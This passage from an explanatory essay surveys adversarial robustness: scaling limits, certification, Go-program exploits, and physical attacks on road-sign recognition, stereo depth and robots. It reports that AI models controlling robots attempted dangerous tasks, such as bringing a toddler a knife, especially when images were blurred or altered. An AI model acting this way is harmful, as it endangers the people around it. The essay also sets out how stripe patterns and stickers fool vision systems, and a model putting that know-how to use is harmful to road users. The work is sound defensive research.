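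The two networks from 2020 come from the same paper. Extra images raised robust accuracy by almost 9 points and clean accuracy by almost 6, which fits Schmidt and colleagues' view that CIFAR-10 is too small for robust training. The synthetic images come from generative models that imitate CIFAR-10.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far this can go. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on synthetic data sets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted a formula to the loss:

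loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. The formula led to better settings. A network with 79 million parameters and more training data reached 71.6%, while the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters and the same computing budget, reached 70.7%.

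Even with perfect synthetic data, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. The best network in the study took a little over 10²¹ operations. A better training method or architecture could change the forecast, which extrapolates over many orders of magnitude from one family of convolutional networks.

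### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

Some of the remaining errors may occur because the attack changed the image so that its original label no longer fits. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network and judged that 727 no longer fitted their label. In some of these, people clearly saw an object of a different category, such as another animal where the label was "horse". If people would also have recognised all the images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

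This is direct evidence that the usual perturbation set is slightly wrong as prior knowledge. A budget of 8/255 includes some changes that alter the right answer, at least in 32 by 32 pixel images. Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. However, the researchers looked for invalid images only among those the network had misclassified, so removing them could only raise its score. A fair count would also include attacked images where the network kept the original label although people now see something else. The sample of three people, all from the research team, is also small.

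### ImageNet and unfamiliar attacks

Progress on RobustBench, the public ranking, seems to have slowed. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that its newest model dates from 2024. The highest ImageNet entry, for a perturbation budget of 4/255, has 62.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and 78.8% on clean images. The 62.1% may be too high. The entry uses MeanSparse, which adds a filtering step to an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, MeanSparse scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack lowered this to 73.1%, which is below the same network's known accuracy under attack without the filter. RobustBench accepts such additional tests because a defence can become too closely adapted to AutoAttack.

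Robust networks are still less accurate on clean images. Bunzel compared the ranked networks with standard networks of the same or a similar architecture and found that the ranked ones were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The best standard network on ImageNet reaches 91.0%, about 12 points more than the most robust network in the ranking.

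The best support for Sutton's position is a larger experiment outside the ranking. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters on a collection of more than a billion captioned images from the web. To save computation, they used small images and a one-step attack for most of the training, then full-size images and a three-step attack for a short final stage. The network reached 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, about 9 points above the best entry in the ranking. Because it is a transformer, this level of robustness does not depend on a convolutional design.

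The network was also more robust to attacks it had not trained on. It trained only on L-infinity changes, but its accuracy under L2 and L1 attacks was about 14 and 13 points higher than that of the best earlier networks trained in this way. It seems to have learned something more general than resistance to one attack, although all three tests involve small changes to pixel values.

Wang and colleagues' result leaves open whether built-in structure helps at this scale, because a fair test would also require training a convolutional network on the same billion images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) reports a closer comparison using smaller networks. Both a transformer and a modern convolutional network were given a few convolutions as a first stage. The convolutional network was more robust to L-infinity attacks, while the transformer's robustness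 carried over better to other kinds of attack.

Good results within one budget are also weak evidence of robustness to larger changes. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench with L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks and argues that using several measures reveals failures that a single measure misses. Its L-infinity budgets go up to 0.3, almost ten times the budget used in the RobustBench ranking, and changes of that size can make an image hard for people to recognise too.

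### Strong Go programs with a blind spot

In Go, the rules determine which moves are legal and who wins, so testing a program doesn't require guessing which changes are harmless. The best programs play far better than any person. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat one of them, KataGo. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not win by playing Go well.

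The attacker lets KataGo form a closed ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not react until it is too late to save the ring. The trick also works against other superhuman programs, and strong human players have learned to use it without a computer's help.

The programs' convolutional design, a form of built-in knowledge, was one possible cause of these failures. Each convolution covers only a few neighbouring points, while a ring spans a large part of the board. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a Go program with a vision transformer instead. They also tried two kinds of adversarial training. One added hand-made positions containing such rings to the training data, and the other repeatedly trained a new attacker and then retrained the program against it. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks,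 but none withstood a newly trained attacker, and most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

The result fits neither Sutton's view nor Marcus's well. Large-scale search and learning produced superhuman play but left a weakness that a person can exploit. The programs also had the rules, the board and tree search built in, and these structures, which Marcus credits for their success, did not prevent the weakness either. Such programs learn mainly by playing against themselves, so they get little training on positions that neither side would normally create, and an attacker can look for weaknesses there.

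### Rewording and altered images in large models

Large language models have learned from far more data than any network described so far, but harmless changes to a question can still affect their answers. Shaib and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar sentence patterns already suggested that size alone does not solve this.

In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on classification tasks. They changed the layout of the prompt in one set of tests and added typing errors, invisible characters or markup in another. None of these changes affects the meaning for a human reader. For each task they used 200 examples, with 200 altered versions of each.

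They kept only tasks on which a model did well with clean prompts and lost more than 1% under the changes, which left nine, so the experiment shows that such failures exist but not how common they are. The models were also base versions, without the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, and they are much smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

Zhou and colleagues trace part of the problem to a systematic shift in a model's internal scores. Random changes to a prompt can move the average score as well as scatter individual scores. Suppose a model answers "yes" when a score is above 0, and typing errors lower the score by 1 on average. A prompt that correctly gets a "yes" with a clean score of 0.8 will then usually get the wrong answer when it contains typing errors. Adding a constant to every score can correct this without retraining the whole model, but it can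 also raise a clean score from just below 0 to above it, turning a correct "no" into a "yes". In their experiments, the correction helped on some tasks but not on others, and on a few tasks the altered prompts improved performance.

More training is not a reliable remedy either. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Seleznyov and colleagues that compared several methods on 52 tasks. Light retraining did not make the models consistently more robust, even when the training prompts varied in format.

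In a small 2024 test, Bartoldson and colleagues showed GPT-4, which accepts images as well as text, the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. It classified 44% of them correctly, compared with about 64% for the study's three human participants. The attack had targeted a different network, so one designed for GPT-4 would probably have caused more errors. But the images are tiny, and people also misclassified many of the clean versions. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures do not describe current systems. People also attack the safeguards of large language and vision-language models, and some researchers doubt that adversarial training is affordable for models of this size.

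## What can be claimed about the reliability of such networks

Neither built-in knowledge nor scale has removed these failures, so anyone who uses a network in a car or a clinic has to decide how far to trust it. The usual evidence is a test score, but it supports a narrower claim than most people assume.

### What a test score shows

Suppose a network classifies 9,900 of 10,000 test images correctly. If the images it classifies in use come from the same source as the test images, the standard error is √(0.99 × 0.01 / 10,000), or about 0.1 percentage points, and the true accuracy is very probably between 98.8% and 99.2%. This calculation doesn't apply to images from other sources, and an attacker chooses images because the network misclassifies them. The standard CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 94.8% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

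As with the cows on beaches, an average can also hide a disaster within the same source. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 images show road signs covered in snow. The network gets 5 of these right, along with 9,895 of the other 9,900:

(5 + 9,895) / 10,000 = 99.0%

The network's accuracy on snowy signs is 5%. If it is used in a region where a fifth of the signs are snowy, its overall accuracy falls to about 81%.

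Testing the snowy signs separately reveals the problem only if there are enough of them. If the network gets ten out of ten right, its true error rate on such signs could still plausibly be 26%, because a network with that error rate would get all ten right about one time in twenty.

### Changed settings and attacks

Tests on data from a different setting are stronger evidence. D'Amour and colleagues' fifty networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, and only a test on pixelated ones revealed larger differences between them. *SeoulTech develops AI framework to assess vision-system robustness* (Awan, 2026) reports that researchers generate images of road signs with realistic wear and tear to show how it can mislead recognition. A good result on such images supports the claim that a network can recognize worn signs, but not that it can recognize signs in fog.

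A good score on written questions is also little evidence of how the same model will behave when it controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models on the same everyday situations, both as written questions and as tasks for a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. In the simulation they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home.

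Adaptive attacks replace typical conditions with the worst the tester can find, but they give only an upper limit on robust accuracy. A certificate, a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size alters the network's answer, gives a limit from the other side:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the strongest attack tried

Ideally, a program would find the true safe distance by ruling out every permitted change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reports that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which means that no known method stays fast as networks grow. Practical certificates therefore guarantee a safe distance that may be shorter than the true one.

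### Certificates from random noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed randomised smoothing, a method that works with any classifier f. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, lets f classify each copy, and returns the most common answer. With two classes, the guarantee follows in four steps:

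1. Suppose f answers "truck" for a share p of the noisy copies of image x, where p is more than one half.
2. An attacker adds a change δ to the image. The noisy copies now scatter around x + δ, and the smoothed classifier still answers "truck" if f does so for more than half of them.
3. The proof uses no other fact about f, so it must allow for the worst possible f with the same p. Such an f puts all its wrong answers as far as possible in the direction of δ, where the attack makes copies more common. Its boundary is a flat surface at right angles to δ, at distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x.
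4. The attack moves the centre of the copies towards that boundary by the length of δ. Until the centre reaches it, more than half of the copies stay on the right side.

The answer therefore cannot change for any δ shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. If σ is 0.5 and f answers "truck" for 90% of the copies, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. For comparison, a change of length 1 could alter a single pixel by 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can guarantee a larger distance from p alone.

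Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with noise hardly protected a network, but their noise was the same size per pixel as the attack. Smoothing uses much larger noise. On a 224 by 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, roughly 300 times the distance within which the prediction is guaranteed not to change, so it masks the attacker's change.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates it by running f many times. If f outputs "truck" for all of 1,000 noisy copies, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives R = 1.23 for the same σ. If it does so for all of 100,000 copies, R is 1.91. A larger guarantee takes more computation, and the guarantee still has a small chance of being false.

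### Certificates from a limit on the slope

Brau and colleagues explain a cheaper certificate that uses the Lipschitz constant L, the limit on a network's slope in the law of robustness. If an attacker moves the input by a length r, the list of scores moves by at most L · r. The worst such movement lowers the top score and raises the second by the same amount, which narrows the gap between them by √2 · L · r. The answer therefore cannot change within a distance of

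R = (top score − second score) / (√2 · L)

With L = 1 and scores of 3 and 2, R is 0.71, and computing it takes a single run of the network.

It is hard to keep L small and to know its value. Multiplying the limits of all the layers gives a simple estimate of L. For twenty layers with a limit of 1.5 each, this estimate is about 3,325, and the same scores would then guarantee a distance of only 0.0002. Designers avoid this by building every layer so that it cannot enlarge a change in its input, which keeps L at 1 or below for the whole network. Training must also push the scores apart, because if they are nearly equal, the guaranteed distance is too small to be useful even when L is small.

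The limit on L builds in only one piece of prior knowledge, the assumption that a small change to an image should have a small effect on the scores. It contains no facts about specific objects such as trucks or birds. Unlike most of the built-in knowledge that researchers have tried, it comes with a proof, which no later attack can invalidate.

### How much anyone can certify

Works such as *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* count these two methods as the best for L2 changes, so comparing them is useful. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best results so far for networks with a limited slope, ahead of BRONet from 2025. The table compares these results with Cohen and colleagues' smoothing results.

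| Network | Images | L2 budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet (2025) | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| BRONet (2025) | ImageNet | 0.14 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
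| Smoothing (2019) | ImageNet | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |

At a budget of 1.0 on ImageNet, the smoothed classifier from 2019 is still well ahead of LipNeXt. However, its guarantees are only probabilistic, and it needs many runs for each image. LipNeXt keeps improving as it grows, up to 2 billion parameters, so the gap may narrow. LipNeXt's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images is far below the 91.0% of the best standard network.

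These certified figures apply to much smaller changes than the best measured ones, such as the 73.7% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10, although the percentages look similar. Their attacker could change every value by up to 8 steps on the 256-step scale. A certificate for an L2 distance of 0.42 covers such changes only up to about 2 steps. On ImageNet, a distance of 1.0 covers two thirds of a step, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) attributes the small guarantees against per-pixel changes to theoretical limits of smoothing, so more computation is unlikely to overcome those limits.

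Certificates based on L also don't cover the standard transformer, the most widely used design. Its attention operation, through which patches exchange information, has no finite L. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks. Smoothing works with transformers because it requires no assumptions about f.

Brau and colleagues add that a certificate proves that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A network that confidently mistakes a truck for an ostrich can receive a certificate for "ostrich". Many ordinary changes to an image are also far larger than any certified distance. For example, a sticker that covers 10 by 10 pixels and shifts each of their 300 values by half the scale changes the image by a distance of 8.7.

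### Stickers on road signs

In laboratory tests, stickers and posters have often stopped a recognition network from detecting a road sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested such attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They rebuilt three published attacks, designed the stickers on two openly available networks, and drove each car past stop signs or 25 mph signs three times per sticker. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against networks other than the one used to design the attack. On the cars, the average was 6.67%. Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, both on the stop-sign function of the same car, and the other 28 never worked.

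Part of the explanation is that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for one second, even when the researchers then hid it for a minute, and dropped it only after driving past. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment of the approach. If it has a 90% chance of working at each of ten independent moments, it hides the sign for the whole approach only 35% of the time. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one success is enough. If the attack has a 10% chance of working at each of the ten moments, the car registers the false sign 65% of the time.

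The low success rate is reassuring about those particular stickers, but it is weaker evidence that the cars are safe. The attackers had no access to the cars' software, and the researchers did not test false signs on the cars. Laboratory attacks can also improve once someone adapts them to the street. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that repeated textures could mislead depth estimation on a computer but worked poorly as printed patches until the researchers put regular gaps between them to form stripes.

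### Stripes and distance

Stereo cameras estimate distance by finding the same point in two pictures taken side by side. If the cameras are B metres apart, with a focal length of F pixels, and the point shifts by s pixels between the pictures, its distance is

F · B / s

Suppose F · B is 84, so a car 10 metres away shifts by 8.4 pixels. If the car has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, a program can easily match a stripe with its neighbour. It then finds a shift of 12.4 or 4.4 pixels and puts the car at 6.8 or 19.1 metres.

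Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used repeating patterns to control the estimated distance of real obstacles, and existing defences didn't help. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated. With one commercial camera, they could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, a pattern shown for half a second triggered emergency braking in a widely used self-driving program.

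The patterns are hard to reconcile with the view that networks fail because they lack prior knowledge, since they fooled two conventional matching algorithms designed from the geometry of stereo vision as well as three neural networks. Knowing the geometry is not enough to identify the right match when several fit the pictures about equally well. The defence proposed in the same study compares how good the competing matches are and suppresses doubtful distance estimates, so it adds knowledge about when the geometry is ambiguous.

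The stripes can appear without anyone intending an attack, as they do on fences. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, says in the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) that this makes the vulnerability a safety problem as well as a security one.

### Robots that cannot see what they hold

Robocurve's RoboSpoof tests directly compare an attack with ordinary bad conditions. Antipov (2026), in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*, reports that five current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, took turns controlling a real robot with two arms and three cameras. They received five dangerous tasks, all of which they should have refused, such as stabbing an object that turned out to be a baby doll or pouring a person a drink from a bleach bottle.

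| Camera images | Dangerous tasks attempted |
|---|---|
| Clear | 81 of 300 (27%) |
| Blurred | 263 of 300 (88%) |
| Altered to look harmless | 291 of 300 (97%) |

The last row is weak evidence about the models' judgement, because a careful person watching the same screen might also use the knife if the image showed an apple where the doll is. Blur is different because a model can detect it. Gemini 4 Argon attempted 45% of the tasks with blurred images, while the other four models attempted 97% to 100%.

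The bottles were empty and the electrical socket had no power. A separate neural network judged whether the robot had attempted each task, and nobody checked afterwards where the objects had ended up. The figures therefore measure whether the robot decided to attempt each task, not whether an injury would have followed.

### Attackers or ordinary conditions

Many engineers worry less about attackers than about dirt, weather and unfamiliar places. The robot tests partly support this view, because blur was nearly as damaging as deliberate deception. Ordinary conditions are also more common than attacks. If a robot's camera is blurred for 1% of dangerous requests and someone alters its images for 0.01%, the rates above imply that blur would lead to about 90 times as many dangerous attempts as the altered images.

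But these frequencies are invented, and none of the experiments measured real ones. Real frequencies also depend on who gains from an error. Few people gain from making a stranger's car brake, whereas spammers constantly try to get past filters and repeat whatever works. Brau and colleagues note that adversarial changes take little computation to find but are rare in ordinary noise, so an attacker can find failures that chance would almost never produce. Ordinary changes are probably the larger danger for cars and robots at present, but that can't be assumed for spam filters and fraud detection.

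### What the law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both dangers. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use, make the system resilient to errors and, where appropriate, take measures against adversarial examples, which the article explicitly mentions. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to follow the instructions and monitor its performance. These rules mostly do not apply to cars, because separate vehicle legislation covers them.

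Under the Act as adopted, these duties were to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and no perturbation budget. A provider could truthfully state 99% accuracy for the network that fails on snowy signs. In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that helps make such statements more precise. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and separates evasion, which includes adversarial examples, from attacks that corrupt the training data. A provider can use these terms to state which kind of attacker a robustness figure assumes, and a buyer can see which kinds were not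 tested.

### Safeguards around the network

Article 15 also allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup systems. Suppose a camera and a second sensor each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if one in ten of the camera's misses has a cause that also makes the second sensor miss, both miss at least one obstacle in 10,000, which is a hundred times as many.

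A neural network and the system added to check it often share causes of failure. An engineer who adds a conventional stereo algorithm as a check gains little protection against stripes, because both have to match the same two pictures. Bhupathiraju and colleagues also tested a system that combines stereo cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and report that their attack affects it too. A different type of sensor removes some shared causes but has other weaknesses. The University of Florida (2022) reported that well-timed lasers can prevent lidar from detecting a pedestrian, and the University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked* (2026) describes how ordinary heat sources can hide real obstacles from thermal cameras or create false ones. Defeating several sensors at once should still be harder than defeating one, provided that the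 system does not treat the road as clear whenever any one sensor reports that it is.

A system can also abstain by handing a case to a person or doing nothing. Robocurve's researchers want robots to stop when they lack information, even if the user insists. This requires a reliable sign that information is missing. A network's own confidence is a poor sign, since Nguyen and colleagues' digit classifier labelled static as digits with 99.99% confidence. Certificates are more dependable for small changes, but if LipNeXt answered on ImageNet only when it could guarantee that its answer was stable within a distance of 0.14, it would withhold about 28% of its correct answers and still give any wrong answers that were stable.

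Monitoring works best against slow changes. A hospital that regularly checks a sample of a network's answers can notice that accuracy has fallen since it bought a new camera. In the driving test, however, the repeating pattern needed only half a second to trigger emergency braking, too little time for a person to step in. Braking was the car's fallback, its safe response to an obstacle, but Rampazzi warns that a sudden stop can endanger the vehicles behind. Engineers therefore have to test the fallback as thoroughly as the network, including what happens when someone triggers it on purpose.
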